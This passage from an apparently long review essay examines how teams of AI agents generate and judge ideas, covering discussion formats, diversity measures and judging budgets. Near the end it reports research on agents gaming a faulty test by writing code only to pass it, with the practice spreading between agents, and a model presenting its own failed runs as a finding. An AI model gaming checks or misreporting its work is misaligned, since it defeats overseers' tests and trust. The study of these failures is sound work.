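Among the senior researchers, silent writing scored lower than open discussion on all 20 topics. The difference among the students is small enough to be chance. On GPT-5.1, silent writing did beat a third format, standard discussion, which scored only 1.66. The paper states that the three formats ranked in the same order on DeepSeek-V3, but it also reports that standard discussion among senior researchers on that model scored 3.09, about level with open discussion and well above silent writing. The results therefore do not fully support the paper's conclusion that designs such as silent writing "consistently yield higher diversity."

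The result may occur because copies of a model tend to give the same answers when they work apart. After silent writing, all 50 discussions would begin with much the same ideas. In an open discussion, the second agent reads what the first one wrote and has to add something, so a small random difference at the start can lead each group to different ideas. Nobody has tested this explanation.

### Experts, students and leaders

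The same study compared five kinds of team. DeepSeek-V3, which wrote the proposals, also rated a sample of 60 from each kind of team on a scale from 1 to 10. The diversity column gives the score the researchers emphasise, which is pooled over all topics.

| Team | Diversity | Overall quality | Novelty | Workability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three first-year PhD students | 8.08 | 7.88 | 6.48 | 7.95 |
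| A leader and two collaborators | 6.93 | 8.03 | 7.08 | 6.43 |
| A senior, a mid-career and a first-year researcher | 6.08 | 8.32 | 7.92 | 6.43 |
| Three senior researchers without set roles | 5.57 | 7.95 | 6.75 | 7.03 |
| An AI researcher, a biologist and a medical researcher | 4.65 | 8.50 | 8.02 | 6.42 |

Chen and colleagues call the differences in quality modest compared with those in diversity. The gap between the students and the experts is only 0.62 points on a ten-point scale, but the judge gave nearly every proposal about 8, so the gap is about one and a half standard deviations of its scores, which is large.

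The expert team has the lowest diversity and the highest novelty. This is possible because each proposal gets its own novelty score, while diversity depends on how much the proposals differ from each other. A proposal can look original by itself even if 30 other groups wrote something similar.

The experts' low diversity may also be due to their fixed roles and instructions. Every expert team consisted of the same three specialists, whatever the topic, and the final instruction told them to fuse AI, biology and medicine. Common words in their titles included "clinical", "biological" and "multi-scale". On neuroscience, their titles repeatedly combined multi-scale modelling, changes in the connections between brain cells, and medical treatment. The students' titles on the same topic ranged over memory, attention and alternatives to the usual method of training neural networks. The result shows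 that one fixed set of roles leads to one kind of proposal, not that expertise narrows a group's ideas. Teams of experts chosen to suit each topic might do better.

The evidence against having a leader is firmer, at least within a topic. Within topics, teams with a leader scored 2.29 and teams of three senior researchers with no leader scored 3.09, although the pooled scores in the table rank these two teams the other way round. The within-topic gap remained when the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, was changed.

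The transcripts suggest how a leader narrows the discussion. In a session on reinforcement learning, which trains a program through rewards, the leader told one collaborator to discuss how a program should balance trying new actions against repeating successful ones, and the other to discuss making the methods work at larger scale. Neither suggested anything else, and the final proposal stayed within the leader's brief. In about 61 per cent of the sessions with a leader, collaborators opened with phrases such as "Building on". They opened with any sign of disagreement in fewer than 1 per cent. In a discussion among students, by contrast, one student began by asking how researchers check their assumptions about cause and effect in real data, a problem that nobody had assigned.

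The prompt partly explains this deference, since it told collaborators to follow the leader's assignments. But seniority alone did not have the same effect. When three agents talked as equals, senior researchers scored slightly higher within topics than junior ones (3.02 against 2.89). Telling the agents what to focus on, instead of inviting them to explore, made no significant difference either.

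These figures should be read with some caution because labels in the appendices conflict. A score of 3.09 is assigned to the three senior researchers in one place and to the expert team in another, and a third place gives the expert team 2.20. Comparisons within one experiment are safer than comparisons across experiments.

**Teams of different models.** In another experiment, the three agents ran on DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. On five topics, this raised the expert team's Vendi score from 2.20 to 2.94. Teams with a leader rose from 2.29 to 2.62, which could be chance, and student teams did not improve. The comparison probably understates the benefit of mixing models, because the Vendi score tends to rise with the number of proposals, and each mixed team wrote only 25 per topic while the single-model teams wrote 50.

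A larger run supports that reading. With 50 proposals on each of the 20 topics, student teams that mixed models scored 3.40, and those running only on DeepSeek-V3 scored 2.76. The mixed teams scored higher on 19 topics. Wenger and Kenett's results were less encouraging, with models from different companies hardly more varied than models from one family. Their models answered separately, so mixing models may help more when agents respond to each other, though the tasks also differed.

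### Agent teams judged by people

Hu and colleagues instead measured the quality of one finished idea. They gave teams six problems, including plastic waste, staff turnover, and an imaginary pandemic that spreads when people say "sorry". Each team had to deliver a single creative idea. GPT-4.1 rewrote every idea in the same plain style so that judges could not recognise the source by its wording. Five trained people then rated each idea for novelty and usefulness. The researchers rescaled both ratings to 0–1 and multiplied them to get a creativity score.

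The 4,541 ideas from agent teams scored 0.297 on average, and 341 ideas from human teams scored 0.151. Almost all of the difference came from novelty, since the two sets were about equally useful. The best agent idea scored 0.77, and the best human idea scored 0.48.

The human teams had three or six members, who talked for up to 12 minutes per problem. People usually lose about half their ideas in this arrangement, and the study included no human nominal groups, so the result compares agent teams with people working in a poor format. The study doesn't show how far the gap would shrink if the same people wrote alone first, and a longer list of ideas doesn't always lead to a better choice.

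The researchers compared five ways for the agents to work, listed here with the scores of two models. GPT-4.1 answers directly, while o3 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. The o3 scores are for its high-effort setting.

| Way of working | What the agents do | GPT-4.1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | one agent gives an idea | 0.253 | 0.306 |
| No discussion | agents propose ideas, rate them all, and the top-rated one wins | 0.212 | 0.322 |
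| Open discussion | agents talk freely, then one sums up the talk as an idea | 0.224 | 0.329 |
| Instructed discussion | in turn, agents accept, revise or replace the current idea | 0.277 | 0.345 |
| Progressive improvement | agents write radical ideas, pick the most novel and make them more useful | 0.296 | 0.324 |
| Iterative refinement | an agent proposes a new idea each turn, and all rate it against the current and recent ones | 0.308 | 0.343 |

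The choice of team method mattered much more for GPT-4.1 than for o3. The best and worst of the five methods differed by 0.096 for GPT-4.1, 0.038 for o3 at low effort and 0.023 for o3 at high effort. Hu and colleagues suggest that a reasoning model already proposes and revises ideas privately, which leaves less for a discussion to add. Teams that mixed DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 gained nothing from any kind of discussion, scoring 0.313 without one and 0.283 after talking freely.

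The overall score for o3 hardly changed between methods, but the ideas differed. Progressive improvement produced ideas that rated 0.67 for novelty and 0.49 for usefulness, while open discussion produced ideas that rated 0.47 for novelty and 0.71 for usefulness. A designer who cares more about one quality than the other would therefore still have a reason to choose between the methods.

### Why a team could do worse than one agent

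GPT-4.1 teams that only proposed and rated ideas scored 0.212, while a single GPT-4.1 agent scored 0.253. A team that picked at random from its own ideas should do about as well as one agent, so the lower score needs explaining.

Poor selection is one possible explanation. The winning ideas averaged only 0.31 for novelty but 0.67 for usefulness, so the agents may have given their highest ratings to sensible, familiar ideas. Rietzschel's students did much the same when he asked them to choose the best ideas from a list. But Hu and colleagues did not check the agents' ratings against the judges'. The teams' personas may also have contributed, since personas made GPT-4.1's ideas less novel in a separate comparison. Chance may account for part of the gap too, because the single-agent figure rests on only 30 ideas.

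It is also unclear whether the gain from iterative refinement comes from discussion or from the team considering more ideas. A session could last 30 turns, each with a new proposal, while a team without discussion stopped after its first batch. Even a weak judge should choose somewhat better from a longer list.

Hu and colleagues tried to rule out the possibility that teams did better simply by using more tokens. Among teams that held discussions, token use was unrelated to creativity after controlling for the type of discussion, the model and the problem. Extending discussions from 30 turns to 60 also made no difference. This is decent evidence that talking for longer doesn't help. But these results leave out the teams that held no discussion, so they can't show whether those teams would have caught up if they had used the same number of tokens to produce more ideas.

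### Seeing each other's first ideas

A comparison in the appendix comes closest to the classic experiment with people. It covers 240 ideas from three-agent teams that held no discussion. In half the teams, the agents wrote their ideas independently, as members of a nominal group do. In the other half, each agent could see the earlier ideas and was told to produce something different. Both kinds of team then rated the ideas and delivered the winner.

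The independent teams scored 0.033 lower, a statistically significant difference (roughly 0.28 against 0.31, going by the averages for the four kinds of model team). Nearly all of the loss was in novelty. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.06, so the true effect could be very small or about twice the estimate.

This comparison resembles electronic brainstorming, where a shared list helps small human groups little because their members seldom repeat each other. Copies of a model repeat each other far more. If a model gives its most common idea half the time, then in half of all runs at least two of three copies answering separately will give that idea, making at least one answer a duplicate. Agents that read earlier ideas and avoid repeating them don't produce these duplicates.

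Hu and colleagues infer that exposure to other ideas matters more than the number of independent ones. Their comparison can't establish that, because it didn't vary the number of ideas. It also can't separate the effect of reading other ideas from the effect of being told to differ from them. Kohn and Smith's students got stuck on ideas just from seeing them, and agents that read a list without being told to avoid its ideas might too.

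### More agents and more personas

Adding agents achieved little in either study. Chen and colleagues tried groups of three to seven.

| Agents in the group | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average Vendi score within topics | 3.09 | 3.22 | 3.24 | 3.37 | 3.32 |

The score rose on 17 of the 20 topics, but by only 7 per cent on average, even though the groups had more than twice as many agents. The researchers treat the falling score per agent as a sign that new agents overlap with existing ones. That ratio is hard to interpret because the score always compares 50 proposals, one from each group, so there is no reason to expect it to double when the groups double in size. A group of seven may well have had more ideas during its discussion, but most of them would have been lost when one agent wrote the proposal.

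In the other study, GPT-4.1 teams of six scored 0.271 and teams of three scored 0.280, a difference that could be due to chance. The larger teams' ideas were more novel but less useful. Human teams of six also did no better than human teams of three, but the larger teams' ideas seemed less novel and more useful.

Personas changed the kind of ideas agents produced more than the ideas' overall ratings. Hu and colleagues wrote personas from descriptions of real participants and gave GPT-4.1 teams either one shared persona, a different one for each agent, or none. The teams' creativity scores were 0.258, 0.267 and 0.269 respectively, too close to tell apart. Agents without personas had more novel but less useful ideas than agents with them. Similarly, DeepSeek-V3's proposals were less novel but more workable with the student personas than with the expert ones. Personas therefore seem able to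 make ideas more practical or more unusual, but there is little sign that they improve ideas overall.

In some teams, agents rated how much they wanted to speak, and the agent with the highest rating spoke next. This lowered creativity slightly, by about 0.015, compared with a random order.

### Discussions that range widely

Both human and agent teams had more creative ideas when their conversations moved across many subjects. Hu and colleagues measured this by turning each message into an embedding and calculating how closely a conversation stayed around its average meaning. In one GPT-4.1 discussion of plastic waste, the agents moved from economic incentives to digital ledgers, biotechnology and then living organisms, and the judges scored the result 0.551. Another team kept improving a contest for reducing plastic use and scored 0.090.

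These are associations, and much of the pattern among agents reflects which model and method a team used. When the researchers controlled for both, the link between staying close to one theme and lower creativity shrank from 0.40 standard deviations to 0.12. The result fits Girotra and colleagues' finding that staying close to the previous idea didn't improve the next one. But nobody has shown that telling agents to change the subject more often would improve their ideas.

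### Why the two studies seem to disagree

A method that produced the same excellent idea every time would score well on Hu and colleagues' measure and very badly on Chen and colleagues' measure. The first measure suits someone who runs one team once and will carry out its suggestion, since it doesn't matter if another team has the same idea. The second suits someone who runs 50 teams to build a shortlist and needs their ideas to differ.

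The studies also used different judges, with people rating the ideas in the study of agent teams and a model rating its own work in the study of proposals. The model's quality ratings deserve less weight, because human experts checked only whether the diversity score matched their impressions. The human ratings of the agent teams' ideas have a weakness too, because GPT-4.1's plain summaries may have left out details that made some ideas more or less convincing.

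The two studies also disagree partly because they used different models. The largest gains from discussion came with GPT-4.1, which answers without long private reasoning. Newer models have since overtaken every model in both studies, and most leading ones now reason before they answer. If these reasoning models behave like o3, discussion format will affect the quality of a single idea less than it did with GPT-4.1. But reasoning may not make ideas more varied, and GPT-5.1's low score in standard discussions suggests that a more capable model can produce less variety.

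### What an equal-budget test would need

Neither study compares agents that discuss their ideas with agents that never interact but use the same number of tokens. Chen and colleagues wrote a prompt for a solitary agent, but it would not have made a fair comparison, because in it they tell the agent that its knowledge is limited by working alone and ask for a proposal that reflects those limits.

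In *Persona-based Multi-Agent Collaboration for Brainstorming*, Straub, Khan and colleagues (2025) had two agents with personas, such as a doctor and a virtual-reality engineer, suggest ways to improve medical training with new technology. Each method had 30 turns. The agents worked separately throughout, together throughout, or separately for 10 turns and then together for 20. Agents that worked together read more text.

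Straub and colleagues found that the method changed how varied the ideas were, and that the personas shaped which subjects the ideas covered. A doctor and an engineer would probably think of different things even when working apart, so personas may supply some of the variety that copies of a model lack. But these findings come from only one question, which is too little evidence to show which method is better in general.

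Other designers have put discussion before idea generation, reversing their order in NGT. *The Virtual Roundtable* (Dorn, Khan and Mumford, 2026) describes a system in which agents discuss a problem, submit ideas, and then vote. Thirteen personas, including a busy working parent and an accessibility advocate, discussed uses for AI smart glasses. Each could submit two ideas and cast five votes, and a separate agent stepped in if a few personas dominated or the group agreed too quickly.

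The idea with the most votes was a mode that keeps all data on the glasses. According to the agent that proposed it, objections from other agents had led it to drop an earlier plan that relied partly on remote servers. This account is weak evidence that the other agents influenced the idea, since a model can write a plausible history for any idea. The voting rule may also favour common ideas, because the system counts a suggestion close to an idea already on the board as a vote for that idea. If the agents run on the same model, the ideas it generates most often will collect the most votes of this kind.

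Dorn and colleagues expect a longer discussion to produce better ideas because the agents will have more viewpoints to draw on. A single session can't show whether the discussion was worth the tokens it used. A fair test would give the same number of tokens to agents working apart, remove the repeats from their lists and have the same judges choose from both sets of ideas. A team of three that refines ideas over 30 turns uses its tokens on 30 proposals and 90 sets of ratings. Separate agents could use the same tokens to write a much longer list.

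## How should a system of agents that generates ideas be organised?

A sensible procedure for agents keeps the steps of the nominal group technique (NGT) in the same order, but the steps themselves need changes because copies of one model have the same knowledge, unlike the members of a human team.

| Step | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|
| 1. Agents write lists of ideas separately | people and agents, with a clear gain only in people |
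| 2. Each agent starts from something different | agents, with gains that depend on the method |
| 3. A program removes duplicates | inferred |
| 4. Agents see some of each other's ideas, late | people, with mixed results in agents |
| 5. Judges rate the ideas without seeing each other's ratings | inferred from how people and agents conform |
| 6. The shortlist keeps places for unusual ideas | inferred from how people choose |

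Separating agents does little by itself. In the closest comparison so far, agents that could read earlier ideas and were told to differ did slightly better than agents working separately. But separate agents can all run at once, and one agent's early idea or bad habit can't spread to the others. To benefit from separation, a designer has to make the agents differ from the start.

### Making separate runs differ

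Raising a model's temperature setting does only a little to make its ideas more varied. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues found that models' stories and other open-ended answers stayed similar even at high temperatures. *SimpleStrat* describes a model that chose rock in 99 of 100 games of rock, paper, scissors.

The *SimpleStrat* method has the model divide the possible answers into types, then picks a type at random and asks for an answer of that type. On questions with many right answers, it covered up to five times as many. A designer can get a similar effect by giving each agent its own sub-question. For the town library, one agent could think about people who work during opening hours, another about teenagers, and a third about people who have never been inside. Dividing a problem into parts also raised the output of human groups.

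Sub-questions can also elicit kinds of ideas that models leave out. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated ideas that models had derived from the scientists' own papers. No model proposed a null hypothesis (that a supposed effect doesn't exist) without prompting, though people do so more freely. One agent could be assigned only to propose null hypotheses.

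**Asking for several answers with probabilities.** Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of the sameness in models' answers to the human preferences used to train them. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers that people had rated equally correct, and found that people rated the more typical answer as more helpful. They treat the reward for an answer as its true usefulness plus *α* times the logarithm of its probability under the model before preference training, and estimate *α* at about 0.6.

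Preference training raises the reward while a penalty of strength *β* keeps the model close to the original. If several answers are equally useful, the trained model gives each one a probability proportional to its original probability raised to the power *γ* = 1 + *α*/*β*. Any positive *α* makes *γ* greater than 1, which favours the answers that were already common. Suppose *β* is 0.3, so that *γ* is 3, and three metaphors for time are equally good:

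| Metaphor | Before preference training | After |
|---|---|---|
| River | 50% | 78% |
| Thief | 30% | 17% |
| Sandwich | 20% | 5% |

Zhang and colleagues address this with a prompt that asks for several responses, such as five, each with its probability. The prompt can also tell the model to draw only on responses with a probability below 0.10. They argue that asking for one joke gets the most typical joke, while asking for a set of jokes with probabilities gets something closer to the original model's whole range.

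In creative writing, the method made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct requests did, and raised human evaluation scores by 25.7 per cent. Larger models gained more than smaller ones. But quality falls when too many candidates are requested in one call, so Zhang and colleagues spread the total over several calls. Their tests used models from 2025 and earlier, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and o3.

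The probabilities may matter less than the list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with simply asking a model for all the answers it could give, on questions with many right answers. The table shows the percentage of the answers each prompt covered within the first 50.

| Prompt | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request for all answers | 88.6 | 89.8 |
| Same request, with probabilities | 89.8 | 84.3 |
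| Verbalized Sampling's own prompt | 79.2 | 68.6 |

The two results can both be right, because listing every correct answer is a different task from writing varied stories. For idea generation, the safest approach is to have each agent list perhaps five ideas instead of one. Asking for probabilities as well adds very little work, and a designer can test whether it helps on the question at hand.

In an earlier comparison, mixing three companies' models raised the variety of student teams' research proposals, though it helped much less when models answered standard creativity tests alone. The best model overall may add little variety. When Chen and colleagues had models write research proposals individually, the more strongly aligned models (trained more to match human preferences) wrote proposals that were more alike and about as good as the others'. Evans found that reasoning models explored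 a wider range of hypotheses than models that answer directly. A designer could therefore try a few models on the question and count the distinct ideas each one adds.

Agents could also each read different documents, such as visitor complaints, another town's annual report or a study of why people stop borrowing books. Among people working by computer, larger groups gained more per person when members had different information. Applying this finding to agents is an inference.

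Giving each agent a persona is the most popular method and one of the least reliable. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, giving each GPT-4.1 agent its own persona lowered novelty from 0.541 to 0.480 and raised usefulness from 0.534 to 0.585, but did not improve overall creativity. Personas may still be useful when the ideas are too impractical, or when a persona raises a subject the others would miss, as a doctor did in the discussion of medical training.

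### Sharing late, and only in part

Once all the lists are in, a program can remove the duplicates. Embeddings can be used to find likely repeats with little compute, but many different ideas have similar embeddings, so a model or a person should check each pair before merging it. The merged entry should keep the clearest original wording. The program should also record how many agents had each idea as a sign of how obvious it is, but this number shouldn't count as votes.

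The agents can then read a selection from the pool and write a second list. People did well when they alternated between writing alone and reading. Silent writing helped Chen and colleagues' agents less, but each group of agents had to merge its ideas into one proposal. A second round of separate lists would avoid the merging, though nobody has compared the two designs.

The medical system in *MDTeamGPT* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) is an example of partial sharing. An agent playing a primary care doctor picks specialists for a case, and each specialist first answers without seeing the others' answers. A lead physician then sorts the answers into points of agreement, conflicts, views held by only one specialist, and a combined summary. The specialists read these notes in the next round, and from then on they see only the notes from the last two rounds. If they don't agree after ten rounds,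 the majority decides.

Using GPT-4 Turbo, the system answered 90.1 per cent of a set of medical exam questions correctly. Exam questions have right answers, so this is little evidence of how well it would generate ideas. But its separate heading for views held by only one specialist would suit an idea pool well, because an ordinary summary tends to drop those views.

Agents that read each other's work can pick up bad habits along with good ideas. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on programming problems in which one test was faulty. Agents could honestly submit correct code that failed the test, report the fault, or cheat by writing code just to pass the test, which the instructions forbade.

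When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 94 per cent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Cheating varied a great deal between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

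Cheating spread even when it was caught. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw it (34 per cent) then cheated. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. After three rounds, 12 per cent of agents were cheating in networks where honest agents gave warnings, compared with 30 per cent in networks without warnings.

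Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem, so the rates won't carry over to idea generation, though the mechanism might. If an AI judge overrates ideas that cite impressive but invented evidence, an agent that sees such an idea win may invent evidence too. This is a reason to show agents ideas without their scores, and to delete rejected ideas from the shared pool instead of marking them as rejected.

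Restarting agents between rounds may help too. Within the same conversation, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rate was 39 per cent. A short list of ideas is safer to pass on than a whole transcript and takes less compute to read.

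### Judging is the likely bottleneck

A system of agents can produce a thousand ideas in minutes, and somebody then has to find the good ones. Models are worse at selecting ideas than at producing them.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly. None met the standard the group expects of its employees, not even the two that top its capabilities index.

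*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in an earlier round of the same tests, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models with so small a token budget that 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. If the same model both writes and judges, a mistake like this could reach the final choice uncaught. In the same tests, the models were good at suggesting research directions but poor at turning them into experiments someone could carry out.

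Epoch AI also asked agents to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The agents' best efforts reached 15 per cent of the human method's gains. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), which reports the result, is subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz considers GPT-6.2 Astra very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted (*Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026). That is one user's opinion, but the risk applies to any system in which models generate ideas for a model to judge.

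The best direct evidence on judging ideas comes from the scientists' ratings. Evans found that automated judges, including leading models, agreed only weakly with the scientists, and that giving the judges relevant literature or a scientist's persona helped only marginally. Training on the scientists' ratings worked better. Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model trained this way, beat leading models by up to 27 per cent and came close to the consistency of human peer reviewers.

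A judge trained this way also learns the preferences of the scientists who taught it. They favoured ideas that resembled their own and cared more about whether an idea was probably true than whether it was new. Rietzschel's students similarly preferred feasible ideas. So a judge that agrees more closely with experts may discard more of the unusual ideas that the earlier steps were meant to produce.

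The judges should be different models from the generators, and each should rate the ideas alone, in a different order, without knowing who wrote them. Ratings for originality and workability should stay separate. A designer can also test the judges by including a few strong human ideas, since a judge that ranks these below ordinary model output is unsuitable.

If the final selection has room for five ideas, three places could go to the ideas with the highest average scores, one to the most original idea that at least one judge thinks workable, and one to the idea that divides the judges most. People should read these five, and preferably a random handful of the rejected ideas, to see what the judges are missing. The three-one-one split is a guess, and a group that needs a safe idea quickly should ignore it.

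### One hundred model calls

Suppose a system has a budget of 100 model calls, each producing either one 200-word idea or some ratings. It could generate 100 ideas in parallel, run ten rounds of discussion among ten agents, or generate 60 ideas and then use 30 calls for judging and 10 for refinement.

The number of calls doesn't show how much the agents read, which differs greatly between the plans. In the discussion, each agent reads everything from the previous rounds. In the mixed plan, each judging call can rate a batch of ten ideas, so 30 calls give every idea five ratings.

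| Plan | Words the models read, besides instructions | Stages that must wait for each other |
|---|---|---|
| 100 parallel ideas | none | 1 |
| Ten rounds, ten agents | 900,000 | 10 |
| 60 ideas, 30 judgements, 10 refinements | about 62,000 | 3 |

The parallel plan leaves no budget for choosing among ideas, so its value depends on who reads the list. For a rough estimate of how much this matters, using the earlier best-of-*n* reasoning, suppose ideas average 50 points with a standard deviation of 10, the quality of any two ideas correlates at 0.5, and each model judge's ratings correlate at 0.2 with true quality.

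| Ideas and judges | Expected score of the chosen idea |
|---|---|
| 100 ideas, random pick | 50.0 |
| 100 ideas, one extra call to a weak judge | 53.5 |
| 60 ideas, five weak judges that make nearly the same mistakes | 53.4 |
| 60 ideas, five weak judges that make unrelated mistakes | 56.8 |
| 60 ideas, perfect judge | 66.4 |
| 100 ideas, perfect judge | 67.7 |

With a perfect judge, the extra 40 ideas add just over one point. Using five judges instead of one adds more than three points if their mistakes are unrelated, but nothing if they are effectively copies, with ratings that correlate at 0.9. The table leaves out the 10 refinements because their value is unknown. A refinement can make an idea worse, so the original should remain a candidate, and comparing the two takes more judging.

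No such formula covers the discussion, because each contribution depends on the ones before it. But in Hu and colleagues' tests, the reasoning model o3 gained little from any form of discussion, and longer discussions didn't help. Ten rounds of free talk is therefore the hardest plan to justify for a current reasoning model, especially since it requires more than ten times as much reading as the mixed plan.

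The choice between the other two depends mainly on how easily ideas can be judged reliably. If a program can check the answer, as with a mathematical proof or code that must run faster, nearly every model call should generate ideas. If people must judge the ideas and have time for only a handful, the mixed plan is probably better, provided the model judges agree reasonably well with people. A designer can check this by having both rate about 50 ideas. Any comparison of the plans should also give each the same number of tokens rather than calls, since one call can write five ideas.

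### How working research systems divide the work

Google's AI co-scientist, introduced in 2025, comes close to the procedure above. One agent generates hypotheses, others review them, and a ranking agent compares them in pairs in a tournament that gives each a rating like a chess player's. Another agent groups similar hypotheses to spot repeats. A further agent refines the leading ideas and enters its versions as new hypotheses, which must win their own matches, so a bad refinement can't replace a good original. The work isn't fully separate, though, because the system simulates debates between experts while generating and ranking, and feeds lessons from the reviews into later prompts.

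In June 2025, Anthropic described a simpler division for a system that researches questions on the web. A lead agent splits the question among subagents, which search at the same time and report only to the lead. On Anthropic's internal test, this system beat a single agent by about 90 per cent, while using around 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. It looks for facts rather than ideas, but it gets variety in the same way, by giving each agent a different part of the question.

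Adding more agents doesn't seem to be enough to make such systems inventive. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reports a study of 900 AI agents in 35 laboratories. Their research was rigorous, but it was less novel than people's and still needed human guidance. In smaller tests, too, adding copies of the same model adds little variety. *PRISM* (2026) describes how repeated attempts by one model keep returning to the same solutions, which makes rare but better ones harder to find.

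### When discussion should come first

Some problems require facts that are split between agents. Suppose three agents plan a new library building. One has the budget, another the engineer's report on the site, and the third the staff rota. Working apart, the first may propose a cheap basement that the site can't support, and the second a sound building that nobody can afford to staff. Removing duplicates and voting won't fix these ideas, because each agent lacked the facts it needed to think of a good one.

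Here the agents should share their facts before anyone proposes anything. People need a meeting for this, but a program can often give every agent all three documents and let them work separately. The agents need to talk only when the material is too long for one agent to read or access rules prevent any one agent from seeing all of it. Even then, they can exchange facts without making proposals, then write their lists alone.

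The other exception is a task that needs a single coherent design. The parts of a computer program or a building have to fit together, and the best entrance from one plan may not suit the best floor layout from another. Anthropic made a similar point about its research system, which works poorly on tasks where all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on each other. One agent can write a complete design, or a few can work it out together. If the budget allows, several agents or teams can each produce a complete design separately, and the judges can then choose between them.
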